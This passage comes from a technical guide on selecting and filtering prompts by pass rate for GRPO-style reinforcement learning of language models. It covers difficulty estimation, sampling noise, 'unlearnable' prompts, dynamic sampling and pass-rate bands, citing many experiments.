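None of these changes can teach the policy to solve a prompt with a true pass rate of zero. Giving every possible rollout the same advantage has no effect on average, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy cannot make all its responses less likely at once. Clipping and length adjustments can upset this balance, but they add no information about the answer. If the pass rate is low but not zero, lowering the probability of the failures makes the rare successes more likely. He and colleagues report gains of 4 to 6 percentage points over GRPO, which may come partly from such prompts, although they acknowledge that their method biases the updates.

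To learn from a prompt it never solves, the policy needs another source of information, such as partial credit. If the reward is the share of tests passed, a program that passes six of ten tests scores higher than others in its group that pass two. This is useful only if passing more tests brings the policy closer to a correct program. A teacher model can also supply a solution. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) trains the policy to imitate a teacher's correct solutions on prompts where all the policy's own rollouts fail, which turns those prompts into ordinary supervised fine-tuning examples.

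Process rewards score parts of a rollout as well as its final answer. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu and colleagues calculate a score for each token from the difference between the policy and the reference model, and this score does not disappear when the final rewards are identical. They also had a language model judge the steps in responses to 500 problems, and it judged 51.5% of the steps in failed responses to be correct. Penalising every token in a group of failures would therefore discourage a lot of sound reasoning.

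Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) propose RL-ZVP in *No Prompt Left Behind*. The method applies standard GRPO to mixed groups. In zero-variance groups, it rewards correct rollouts and penalises wrong ones, and sets the size of each token's update according to the token's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy was when choosing it. They report significantly higher accuracy than GRPO for models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters.

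RL-ZVP helped much less in a later test. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added it to a version of GRPO that also stores and reuses prompts. Adding it raised the scores of two small models by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. The prompt reuse may have left less for RL-ZVP to improve, and the paper proposes a competing method. Still, the small gains suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the rest of the training setup.

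Penalising groups of failures can also make training unstable. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports two runs that used the same settings and were both dominated by negative updates. One remained fairly stable, but the other collapsed after about 78 steps, with more and more questions going completely unsolved.

### A large update can still do harm

A prompt that the policy rarely solves can produce large advantages without improving its reasoning. In the study that included the 190-problem test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was also trained repeatedly on single problems, including some that it had failed in all eight initial attempts. Two of these looked almost worthless at first but later produced strong updates. Training on one raised the average reward from 0.00 to 0.99 and the model's MATH-500 score from 64.0% to 70.2%. Training on the other raised the reward from 0.02 to 1.00,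 but the MATH-500 score fell to 48.0%.

The effect of training on a problem depends on which rollout happens to succeed. One harmful problem was to find an angle in a diagram, and the model was rewarded for writing only the boxed answer, 40. Training reinforced this habit, and the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Most of the shortening came in the first 20 steps, before the scores fell, so a sudden drop in response length can be an early warning.

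## Measure how hard each prompt is for the model being trained

A developer has to estimate pass rates to find prompts that the policy solves sometimes but not always. A pass rate depends on both the prompt and the policy, so the remainder puzzle has a different pass rate for each model that attempts it.

Albalak and colleagues measured the difficulty of the problems in their dataset by having Llama-3.1-8B attempt each one 64 times. The model solved 28.6% of the problems more than 80% of the time and 36.5% less than 20% of the time, which leaves about a third in between. It solved almost none of the problems from HARP and Omni-MATH, two collections of competition mathematics, so those would give it hardly any training signal, though they might be about right for a stronger model. For stronger models, the team suggests keeping only problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 40% of the time,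 which would leave more than 120,000.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares two models of the same family on the same mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 32.4% of the problems in every rollout, and the 32-billion-parameter model solved 42.0%. The share with both correct and incorrect rollouts, which is the useful part for GRPO, fell from 46.2% for the smaller model to 37.3% for the larger one. The share that the model never solved hardly changed (21.4% and 20.7%), possibly because some of those problems have wrong reference answers.

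Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, sorted 15,470 problems into never, sometimes and always solved, using eight rollouts per problem. When they switched from OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to its gpt-oss-120b, 32.3% of the problems changed category. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a second set of eight rollouts from the same model would also have moved some problems.

Training can stall when prompts are too hard for the model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) describes two models trained with the same data and algorithm. Qwen3-4B kept improving, while Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, soon stalled. Qwen2.5-7B improved much more when it was trained on problems chosen so that its pass rates had the same distribution as Qwen3-4B's on the full dataset. It needed easier problems despite having more parameters, so parameter count would have been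 a poor guide to how hard the problems should be.

### Settings that change the estimate

Even for one model, the pass rate depends on how the developer measures it. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recommends publishing each estimated pass rate with the model, sampling procedure, verifier, number of rollouts, temperature and date.

The length limit can greatly affect how hard a problem appears. When Lu and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of problems it never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6%, so many seemingly impossible problems only required a longer response. The developer should therefore measure difficulty with the limit that training will use, and record how many rollouts reach it. If all eight rollouts finish with wrong answers, the problem may be too hard, but if all eight reach the limit, raising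 it may be enough.

The sampling temperature should also match the one used in training. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, so its rollouts are practically identical and the measured pass rate is nearly always 0 or 1.

Verifier errors also change the estimated difficulty. The Skywork developers scored the same rollouts with four verifiers and got four different distributions of difficulty. Suppose a verifier rejects 14% of correct answers at random. A prompt that the policy always solves then appears to have an 86% pass rate, and 70% of its groups of eight rollouts contain at least one apparent failure. The prompt looks useful only because the verifier's mistakes create differences in reward.

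The date of a difficulty measurement matters because the policy changes during training. In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared existing ways of estimating difficulty with fresh rollouts from the current policy. The estimates were off by more than 0.25 on average, or about two rollouts in eight, and the errors began to grow after about 40 steps. However, two fresh measurements of the same policy also differed by about 0.17, so part of the apparent error was noise in the fresh rollouts.

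Fresh rollouts avoid outdated estimates but take a lot of compute. Albalak and colleagues generated about 30 million rollouts with Llama-3.1-8B, nearly six times as many as in R1-Zero's whole training run, though from a much smaller model. Several methods try to predict difficulty with few or no extra rollouts. One, *FADE* (2026), adapts a statistical model from exam design that separates a test-taker's ability from a question's difficulty.

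### How far a small sample can be off

If the rollouts are independent, the standard error of a pass rate estimated from N of them is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With eight rollouts and a true pass rate of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated pass rate is √(0.25/8) = 0.18, so estimates of 3/8 and 5/8 are both unsurprising. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

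The last column of the table gives the highest pass rate a prompt could plausibly have if every rollout failed. At that rate, every rollout in a sample would still fail 5% of the time.

| Rollouts | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Chance of no success at p = 0.1 | Highest plausible pass rate after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 43% | 31% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 19% | 17% |
| 32 | 0.09 | 3% | 9% |
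| 64 | 0.06 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 128 | 0.04 | Almost 0 | 2% |

Eight failures therefore say little about whether a prompt is too hard. The policy might solve it nearly a third of the time.

Interpreting a low score also requires knowing roughly how hard the other prompts in the collection are. Suppose 900 prompts have a true pass rate of 2% and 100 have one of 20%. With eight rollouts per prompt, the policy will solve about 125 of the 2% prompts and about 34 of the 20% prompts exactly once. All of these prompts get an estimated pass rate of 12.5%, but nearly four in five have a true pass rate of 2%.

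### The claim that some prompts cannot be learned

Chen, He and Zhao (2026) reported in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* that policies do not improve on many of the prompts they sometimes solve, even though any group with both successes and failures produces an update.

They trained three small models on mathematics and studied the prompts with an initial pass rate below 0.1. They called a prompt "unlearnable" if training produced at least one correct rollout but the final pass rate, measured with 32 rollouts, was still below 0.1. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and kept only the prompts that met this definition in all three runs.

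| Model | Unlearnable in every run | Learnable in every run | No correct rollout in at least one run | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

The remainder, calculated from the other columns, consists of prompts that were learnable in some runs and unlearnable in others. For two of the models, these made up about a fifth of the hard prompts, an early sign that the labels were not very stable.

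Chen and colleagues then tested several possible explanations, mainly on Qwen2.5-0.5B. A shortage of successes did not seem to be the cause. The gap between learnable and unlearnable prompts remained when they gave every group exactly one correct rollout and seven wrong ones, reusing earlier successes where necessary. Training on only the unlearnable prompts, with 64 rollouts each, did not help much, and neither did loosening GRPO's limits on each update. Even supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger model left the unlearnable prompts far behind the others.

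Chen and colleagues found a possible explanation in the gradients. A rollout's gradient is the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters. If two prompts have similar gradients, training on one should also help with the other. The gradients of the unlearnable prompts had little in common with those of other prompts or with one another. They concluded that the model represents these problems in a flawed way that reinforcement learning cannot easily repair.

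The correct rollouts on these prompts also tended to contain worse reasoning, according to GPT-5-mini. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a three-dimensional region. It described the region as a flat square with some corners outside the permitted range, calculated an area of 256 and multiplied it by 1/8 without justification. The result, 32, was correct, but rewarding this rollout would not teach the model to find volumes.

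The reward on some prompts labelled "unlearnable" still rose sharply during longer training, but accuracy on other problems fell, so the model may have been memorising those prompts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is a practical tool and that some prompts will always lie close to it.

### How reproducible the labels are

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, examined how much these labels depend on chance. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times on 1,023 prompts from MATH, with the same threshold of 0.1. Their setup differed from the original mainly in limiting responses to 1,024 tokens instead of 5,120.

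They measured the agreement between two sets of hard prompts with the Jaccard index, the number of prompts in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. If two labellings each pick out 100 prompts and share 77 of them, the index is 77/123 = 0.63.

To predict the agreement for a given number of rollouts, let q be the probability that one labelling marks a prompt as hard. Two independent labellings both mark it with probability q², and at least one marks it with probability 2q − q². The predicted index is then

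$$J_N = \frac{\text{average of } q^2}{\text{average of } (2q - q^2)}$$

where the averages run over all the prompts. With eight rollouts and a threshold of 0.1, a prompt counts as hard only if every rollout fails, because one success already gives 12.5%. For a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.1, q is 0.43. Both labellings therefore include it 19% of the time, while at least one does so 68% of the time.

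Chakma and colleagues estimated the distribution of true pass rates from 128 rollouts per prompt, correcting for sampling noise, and calculated the index from that distribution. They also measured the agreement directly for some sample sizes by labelling the same model twice.

| Rollouts per prompt | Predicted Jaccard index | Measured Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | – |
| 16 | 0.73 | – |
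| 32 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 | – |
| 2,111 | 0.95 | – |

They fixed the predictions for 40 and 64 rollouts before collecting the data, and both measurements fell within the predicted ranges. This makes the method fairly convincing, although the last two rows are projections beyond the data. The numbers apply only to this model, dataset and threshold. A dataset with few prompts near the threshold would need far fewer rollouts.

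More rollouts can make agreement slightly worse, because the number of successes has to be whole. With a threshold of 0.1, the limit is one success for both 10 and 19 rollouts, which is 10% of the smaller sample but only about 5% of the larger one. The predicted index is 0.74 for 10 rollouts and 0.72 for 19. It therefore makes sense to choose a sample size at which the threshold equals a whole number of successes.

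Most of the instability in the labels came from measuring the models rather than from training them. At 32 rollouts, labels from separately trained models had an agreement index of 0.75, and two sets of labels from the same model had an index of only 0.80. Relabelling the same model therefore produced about 81% as much disagreement as labelling a separately trained one.

### Combining several runs can change the set

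The rule for combining runs had a larger effect than the choice of run. Chakma and colleagues started with 292 prompts that had scored below the threshold in 128 rollouts. Depending on the training run, labels from a single run marked 145 to 150 of them as unlearnable, leaving 142 to 147. The published rule, which excludes a prompt if any of the five runs never solved it, left 74. Excluding a prompt only if none of the five runs solved it left 228.

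Requiring several noisy labels to agree removes errors, but it also removes prompts that belong in the set. A prompt with a true pass rate of 5% scores below 0.1 in about 93% of samples of 32 rollouts, but the chance that it does so in all five of five samples is only 68%. As the number of runs increases, the only prompts certain to remain are those the model never solves, and the published rule excludes those for having no correct rollouts, so enough runs would leave almost no prompts. Chen and colleagues combined three runs rather than five, so their sets were probably less distorted.

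The published rule excluded 218 prompts because they had no correct rollouts in at least one run, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in the later 128 rollouts.

Pooling a prompt's rollouts into one pass rate gives more consistent difficulty labels than splitting them into blocks. Chakma and colleagues compared the two methods using 128 rollouts per prompt from the same model. Labels based on one pass rate from all 128 agreed across repeats with an index of 0.88. The index was 0.79 when the rollouts were split into four blocks of 32 and a prompt was labeled hard only if it counted as hard in all four. Developers should therefore store the number of successes and attempts for each prompt instead of a label such as "hard". They can then add later rollouts from the same policy to the count, and run extra rollouts on prompts near a threshold before deciding whether to remove them.

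### Slow learning, with no settled cause

Chakma and colleagues also tracked how fast the model learned from the groups of prompts that Chen and colleagues had published. Average reward rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps on the "unlearnable" prompts (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.059) and by 0.112 on the learnable ones. So the model still improved on the "unlearnable" prompts, at a little over a third of the rate on the learnable ones.

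This shows that at least some prompts in the group can be learned, but an average doesn't show that all of them improve. The average would be the same if about a third of the prompts were mislabelled and improved normally while the rest did not improve at all. Because the labels are so unstable, some mixture of the two explanations seems likely.

The gradient evidence weakened but did not disappear. Each prompt's gradient is an average over its correct rollouts, and hard prompts have fewer of them. In samples of 200 rollouts, the unlearnable prompts had a median of 8 correct ones and the easy prompts had 65. Averages over fewer rollouts are noisier and so look less alike. Before correction, gradients within the easy group were 2.33 times as similar to one another as those within the unlearnable group. With 11 correct rollouts for every prompt, the ratio fell to 1.54. Only 28 of 71 unlearnable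 prompts had enough correct rollouts for this comparison, and they were probably the easier ones. Chen and colleagues had sampled 1,000 rollouts per prompt, so this noise should have affected their results less.

The number of mixed groups and the size of the updates also fail to explain why the unlearnable prompts improved slowly. These prompts produced mixed groups about two-thirds as often as the learnable ones, which gave the model fewer chances to learn from them, but 35 of 156 prompts had at least as many chances as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly. Dividing by the standard deviation made the updates for unlearnable prompts about 17% larger than for easy prompts.

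The successful rollouts may have been poor examples, like the volume calculation that reached 32 by accident. Chakma and colleagues could not check this because they did not save the text of the training rollouts. The cause of the slow learning is still unknown.

### Unstable labels and final accuracy

Unreliable difficulty labels do not necessarily make a worse model. Chakma and colleagues trained models after removing prompts according to two similar definitions of difficulty. Filtering by one definition removed about 5.0% of the usable training signal, and filtering by the other removed 27.6%. With five training runs for each definition, accuracy on held-out problems differed by less than one percentage point between the two.

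This does not prove that the two definitions are equally good. Chakma and colleagues say that their experiment could not reliably detect a difference of less than a point, so it could easily have missed a real effect of half a point. The result also comes from one small model and about a thousand prompts, and a larger model or a longer run might be more sensitive to which prompts a filter removes.

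## Choose which difficulties to keep and when to filter

After estimating each prompt's pass rate, p, a developer has to decide which prompts to keep. In theory, prompts with middling pass rates are best, because the variance of a pass/fail reward, p(1 − p), is highest when p is one half. The developer also has to decide whether to apply the pass-rate limits once before training, after each group of rollouts, or just before generating the rollouts. The timing affects how much compute is used and how accurate the trained model is.

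### Filtering once, before training

The simplest filter runs the starting policy several times on every prompt and keeps the prompts whose pass rates fall within a fixed range. To train a model that checks scientific diagrams, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026, *SciGen-Verifier*) sampled eight rollouts per query and kept 15,000 queries with one to seven correct rollouts.

Filtering a pool of 50,000 prompts this way takes 400,000 rollouts, about two-thirds as many as a 300-step training run with 256 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. The developer only has to filter once and can reuse the results for other runs that start from the same model.

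But the results become outdated as the policy improves. If its pass rate on the remainder puzzle rises from 0.5 to 0.95, about two-thirds of the puzzle's groups of eight will have identical rewards, yet the puzzle stays in the set. A prompt that the starting policy failed eight times remains excluded, even if the improved policy could now solve it a third of the time.

Bae and colleagues compared filtering prompts once, using the starting policy's pass rates, with filtering throughout training, using the current policy's pass rates. Both filters kept prompts with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on competition problems with 16 rollouts per prompt. Filtering once gave an average of 26.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, the same as no filtering, while filtering throughout training gave 29.8%.

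Filtering once worked better, reaching 28.4%, when the pass rates came from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model solved the selected problems more often than the starting policy did, but less often than the fully trained policy did. Its pass rates may therefore have been closer to those of the policy partway through training. If so, a developer who can only filter once should choose prompts that are slightly too hard for the starting policy.

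Another option is to filter again between stages of training, as the POLARIS recipe (2025) does. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*. The model scored 38.7% with this method and 37.9% with plain GRPO, and the method used about 10% more computing time.

### Dynamic sampling after the rollouts

*DAPO* (2025), a widely used extension of GRPO, filters at every step using the rollouts it has just generated. This is called dynamic sampling:

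1. Draw some prompts and generate a group of rollouts for each.
2. Score the rollouts and discard the zero-variance groups.
3. Draw more prompts and repeat until enough mixed groups remain to fill the batch.
4. Update the policy on the full batch.

The pass rates are always current, but the developer has to generate rollouts for groups that are then discarded. If a share d of the groups is discarded, filling the batch takes 1/(1 − d) times as many rollouts. At 60%, that is 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as many. A batch of 256 groups of eight rollouts then needs 640 prompts and 5,120 rollouts, of which 3,072 are discarded.

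Drawing prompts in whole batches requires even more rollouts. Two batches of 256 would provide only about 205 mixed groups, so the program would have to draw a third, generating 6,144 rollouts in all. Bae and colleagues avoid most of this surplus by starting a new prompt whenever there is room, instead of waiting for a whole batch to finish.

In a comparison by Okonkwo and colleagues, dynamic sampling discarded 59% of groups and used 2.41 times as many rollouts as plain GRPO. Training took 41.6 hours instead of 19.8. The number of extra rollouts depends on the group size, because larger groups are more often mixed. Dynamic sampling needed 3.4 times as many rollouts as GRPO when the group size was four, but only twice as many when it was 16.

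A narrower band also requires generating more rollouts. Suppose the true pass rates in a pool are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 16 rollouts per prompt, every number of successes from 0 to 16 is then equally likely. Fifteen of these 17 outcomes are mixed, seven fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and three fall between 0.4 and 0.6. For each group it keeps, the program therefore has to generate about 1.1 groups if it accepts any mixed outcome, 2.4 if it uses the 0.3 to 0.7 band, and 5.7 if it uses the 0.4 to 0.6 band.

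Bae and colleagues found that with a band of 0.4 to 0.6, the policy passed plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many steps. But filling each batch took so many rollouts that the whole run took longer.

### Predicting difficulty before the rollouts

A predictor can avoid most of this computation by rejecting prompts before the policy attempts them. GRESO (2025) tends to skip prompts whose recent groups had zero reward variance. It skips them at random rather than permanently, so the policy can attempt them again later. Prompt curriculum learning (2025) trains a value model, a network that predicts the reward, and uses it to find prompts with pass rates near 0.5.

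Zhao and colleagues use BERT, a small language model, to predict the policy's pass rate from the text of the question. For the first 100 steps, the policy trains on all prompts while BERT learns from the results. After that, the policy attempts only prompts with a predicted pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8, and BERT keeps learning from those attempts. If BERT wrongly rejects a prompt, the policy doesn't attempt it, so BERT gets no result that could directly correct the mistake.

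With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this method averaged 39.4% on five benchmarks and used 530 GPU-hours, almost the same as GRPO's 528. DAPO averaged 39.8% but used 905 GPU-hours. DAPO also changes other parts of GRPO, so the fairest test replaces only DAPO's dynamic sampling with the predictor. That version averaged 40.3% and used 530 GPU-hours, 41% fewer than DAPO, with no loss of accuracy.

Okonkwo and colleagues propose a method called ARCUS, which keeps a running estimate of each prompt's pass rate and how uncertain that estimate is. Each step has four parts:

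1. Adjust the estimates for the policy's likely improvement since it last attempted each prompt.
2. Draw 25% more prompts than the batch needs, favouring those that are close to a target pass rate and likely to produce mixed groups.
3. Generate the rollouts and update the estimates.
4. Train on the mixed groups, up to the batch size.

The adjustment is needed because a prompt that looked moderately difficult when the policy last attempted it is probably easier now. Two earlier methods that relied on past results drifted toward prompts with true pass rates of 0.75 to 0.8.

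The table compares four methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each with 300 updates.

| Method | Rollouts | Share of generated groups that were mixed | Hours | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without selection | 0.61 million | 47% | 19.8 | 44.1% |
| GRESO | 1.05 million | 58% | 30.7 | 45.2% |
| Dynamic sampling | 1.48 million | 41% | 41.6 | 45.7% |
| ARCUS | 0.77 million | 79% | 24.1 | 46.9% |

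Comparing methods after the same number of updates favours those that use more rollouts. With dynamic sampling's 1.48 million rollouts, plain GRPO could have made over 700 updates and might have closed some or all of the gap. The evidence for ARCUS over dynamic sampling is stronger, because ARCUS scored higher with about half the rollouts. But its designers ran the comparison and may have tuned ARCUS more carefully than the other methods.

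### Pass-rate bands in 2026 recipes

Recent recipes use quite different limits, partly because they have different aims.

| Recipe | Prompts used for training | When it filters | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, *SciGen-Verifier* | 1 to 7 correct out of 8 | Before training | Remove only prompts with no observed signal |
| Zhao and colleagues | Predicted pass rate of 0.2 to 0.8 | Before each step's rollouts | Save rollouts |
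| Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE* | Above 0 and at most 0.5; permanently removed above 0.8 | After the rollouts | Learn from successes on harder prompts |
| *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, warm-up | At most 0.75, and usually much lower | Before training | Prepare the model for long, hard problems |
| ZAYA1-8B, adjustable puzzles | Start near 0.5; harder above 0.7, easier if all rollouts fail | During training | Keep puzzles near the limit of the model's ability |

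Because Chen and colleagues' queries ask for yes-or-no judgements, their wide band also lets through nearly every query that the model can only guess.

Permanent removal can also discard prompts by mistake. Zhang and Stratos use eight rollouts, so a pass rate above 0.8 means at least seven successes. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.6 reaches this by luck about 11% of the time. Requiring the same result on two separate visits would reduce the risk to about 1%, but prompts that really are easy would need one more group of rollouts before removal.

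### How much filtering improves accuracy

Bae and colleagues compare difficulty bands in the most detail. They filtered throughout training and always refilled the batch, so the runs differed only in which groups they kept.

| Pass rates kept | Average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3% |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
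| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |

The 27.3% may be a misprint, because the five benchmark scores listed for that band average 28.1%. With either figure, removing zero-variance groups helped, and narrowing the band helped further, until about 0.2 to 0.8. The three narrowest bands are too close in accuracy to separate them, so the one that needs the least compute, 0.2 to 0.8, seems the best choice.

For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 39.6% without filtering to 39.9% without zero-variance groups and 41.8% with the 0.3 to 0.7 band.

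Bands that removed only easy prompts or only hard ones did worse than no filtering, with averages of 23.8% to 25.9%. This is hard to explain, because removing only the prompts that the policy never solves and then refilling the batch should increase the number of mixed groups, yet accuracy fell to 24.9%. Bae and colleagues argue that training needs a balance of successes and failures. Chance may also have contributed. They report only one score for each band, so a difference of a point or two between bands is weak evidence that one is better.

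The benefit of filtering also depends on the prompt set. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three datasets and found that their filter added 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5 points over GRPO. The gain was smallest on the dataset where most prompts already suited the model, and larger where the filter rejected more prompts as too easy or too hard.

The training algorithm matters too. Zhang and Stratos's method, ReNCE, divides each group into its highest-scoring rollouts and the rest, then makes each of the highest-scoring ones more likely relative to the rest. They trained Qwen3-4B with this method and with DAPO, using two upper limits on the pass rate:

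| Method | Only zero-variance groups removed | Pass rates above 0.5 also removed |
|---|---|---|
| ReNCE | 58.9% | 63.0% |
| DAPO | 61.8% | 61.5% |

Removing the easier prompts raised ReNCE's score by 4.1 points but barely changed DAPO's. With the easier prompts included, ReNCE improved at first and then became unstable. Zhang and Stratos suggest that groups with few failures give their method too little to contrast. The result is therefore weak evidence for using a limit of 0.5 with GRPO or DAPO.

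### Faster training or a better final model

Most of these experiments stop after a fixed number of steps, so a method that only learns faster looks as if it produces a better model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated the two effects by fitting a curve to each run:

$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

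Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, R_C is the pass rate on held-out problems after an amount of compute C, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two methods both start at a pass rate of 0.35, have a ceiling of 0.61 and have B = 2, but one reaches its halfway point after 2,000 GPU-hours and the other after 3,000. At 4,000 GPU-hours, their pass rates are 0.56 and 0.52, a clear lead for the first method. At 16,000 GPU-hours, they are 0.606 and 0.601. The first method was faster, but the final models are almost equally good.

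Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 16 rollouts per prompt and tested two filters. The first left zero-variance groups out of the loss without replacing them, so it needed no extra rollouts. For the second, they permanently removed prompts once their pass rate reached 0.9, reasoning that an easy prompt usually stays easy. In early tests, both filters raised the fitted ceiling.

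The team then combined these filters with other improvements and removed one component at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. Three repeats of the full recipe suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 in the ceiling, so a small effect on final accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

These longer runs suggest that difficulty filtering mostly saves compute, at least when the rest of the recipe is good. That is still useful because few developers train until accuracy stops rising. But a gain of two points after 300 steps may not last through a much longer run. Khatri and colleagues did not test narrow pass-rate ranges such as 0.3 to 0.7, so those could still affect the accuracy at which training levels off.

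### Middling prompts or hard ones

Some developers choose prompts with pass rates well below 0.5. *DRIVE* (2025), on competitive programming, kept the hardest problems and sampled 64 rollouts for each. With that many rollouts, even a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 produces a mixed group nearly every time.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, give a theoretical argument for prompts that are somewhat harder than 0.5. They estimate how much one update raises the pass rate, and find that the gain is roughly proportional to

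$$p(1-p)^2$$

This is highest at p = 1/3. Compared with p(1 − p), it has an extra factor of 1 − p, which favours prompts where the policy has more room to improve. The formula is an approximation, and Li and colleagues describe it as idealised.

ARCUS sets its target difficulty according to group size. It moves the target to the lowest pass rate at which the predicted share of mixed groups is within three percentage points of the maximum. By the formula for zero-variance groups, that rate should be about 0.40 for groups of four, 0.34 for groups of eight and 0.20 for groups of 16. In training, the targets settled at 0.43, 0.29 and 0.18.

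Moving the target gradually from 0.5 towards harder prompts also helped. With groups of eight, this gave an average accuracy of 46.9%, compared with 46.3% for a target fixed at 0.5 and 46.1% for one fixed at 0.29 from the end of the warm-up. The differences are small, but they suggest that hard prompts are more useful later in training.

When Bae and colleagues kept only prompts with pass rates below 0.6, they got 25.8%, slightly worse than with no filtering. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Zhang and Stratos's result, because Bae and colleagues' band included prompts that the policy never solved, while Zhang and Stratos's requires at least one success in each group. A test of hard prompts should exclude unsolved ones, or it will partly measure the effect of wasted rollouts.

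Hard prompts also depend more on an accurate verifier. If the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect rollouts, about 1% of rewarded rollouts are wrong at a pass rate of 0.5, but about half are wrong at a pass rate of 0.01. Large groups amplify each error, because GRPO gives a single success an advantage of +7.94 in a group of 64 rollouts, compared with +2.65 in a group of eight.

Prompts of medium difficulty are therefore safer when groups are small, the verifier is imperfect or training is at an early stage. Harder prompts make more sense when the developer can run large groups, trusts the verifier and reference answers, and mainly wants better results on difficult problems. ARCUS followed this pattern, beating GRPO by 4.2 points on the 2024 AIME but by only 1.4 on the easier MATH-500.

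### What to do with prompts that are too hard

Li and colleagues warn that deleting the hardest prompts can remove the problems a model still has the most to learn from. In one of their runs, the model still failed every attempt on about 20% of prompts late in training.

Their solution is to give hard prompts more rollouts. If the first rollout fails, the policy needs another 1/p rollouts on average to get a success. If the first succeeds, it needs another 1/(1 − p) to get a failure. The expected number of rollouts before a group is mixed is therefore

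$$1 + \frac{1-p}{p} + \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - 1$$

Getting a mixed group, with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout, takes an average of 3 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 100 at a pass rate of 0.01. At 0.01, 229 rollouts give a 90% chance of a mixed group.

Generating that many for every prompt would take far too much compute, so Li and colleagues keep the total fixed and move rollouts from prompts that need few to prompts that need many. They estimate each prompt's pass rate p from the previous pass through the data. They choose the allocation with the highest total value, where a prompt's value is its chance of producing a mixed group multiplied by p(1 − p)². For example, four rollouts at a pass rate of 0.35 have about the same value as 16 at 0.19.

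Some prompts received up to 93 rollouts. Across Qwen models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, average scores rose by about 2 to 4 points. Li and colleagues estimate that uniform groups would need about twice as much compute to match these gains. But the value formula assigns zero value to a prompt with an estimated pass rate of zero, so prompts with no recorded success need a separate rule.

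If more rollouts would take too much compute, a hint can make the prompt easier. For the version of the remainder puzzle with divisors 101, 103 and 107, a hint might suggest combining two of the conditions before using the third. A partial solution would give the result of combining the first two, leaving only the last step to the policy. Since the hint or partial solution is part of the prompt, GRPO trains the policy only on what it writes afterwards.

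Every rollout in a group should get the same hint. Otherwise, training may reinforce rollouts that scored higher because they had more help. A hint can also make the answer easy to guess, so the developer should repeat the earlier guessing test with the hint included. As the pass rate rises, the developer can shorten the hint and eventually remove it, because success with help does not show that the policy can solve the original problem.

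For puzzles that a program generates, developers can lower the difficulty. The ZAYA1-8B developers did this with 400 puzzle generators. When all 16 rollouts failed, the training program made the generator's next puzzles one level easier, and when more than 70% succeeded, it made them one level harder. They did not test this stage separately, so its contribution to the final model is unknown.

The option that takes the least compute is to set the prompt aside and retry it with a later checkpoint, a version of the policy saved further into training. Retesting 10,000 prompts with eight rollouts each takes 80,000 rollouts. If a prompt's pass rate has risen to 0.1, there is a 57% chance that at least one of its eight rollouts succeeds. The developer should check the reference answers of the prompts that still fail before using more compute on them.

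## Remove prompts that overlap with test sets

A prompt can pass every check so far and still spoil an evaluation. If the remainder puzzle appears in both the training set and a test set, the model's score on it reflects practice on that exact question rather than an ability to solve new ones.

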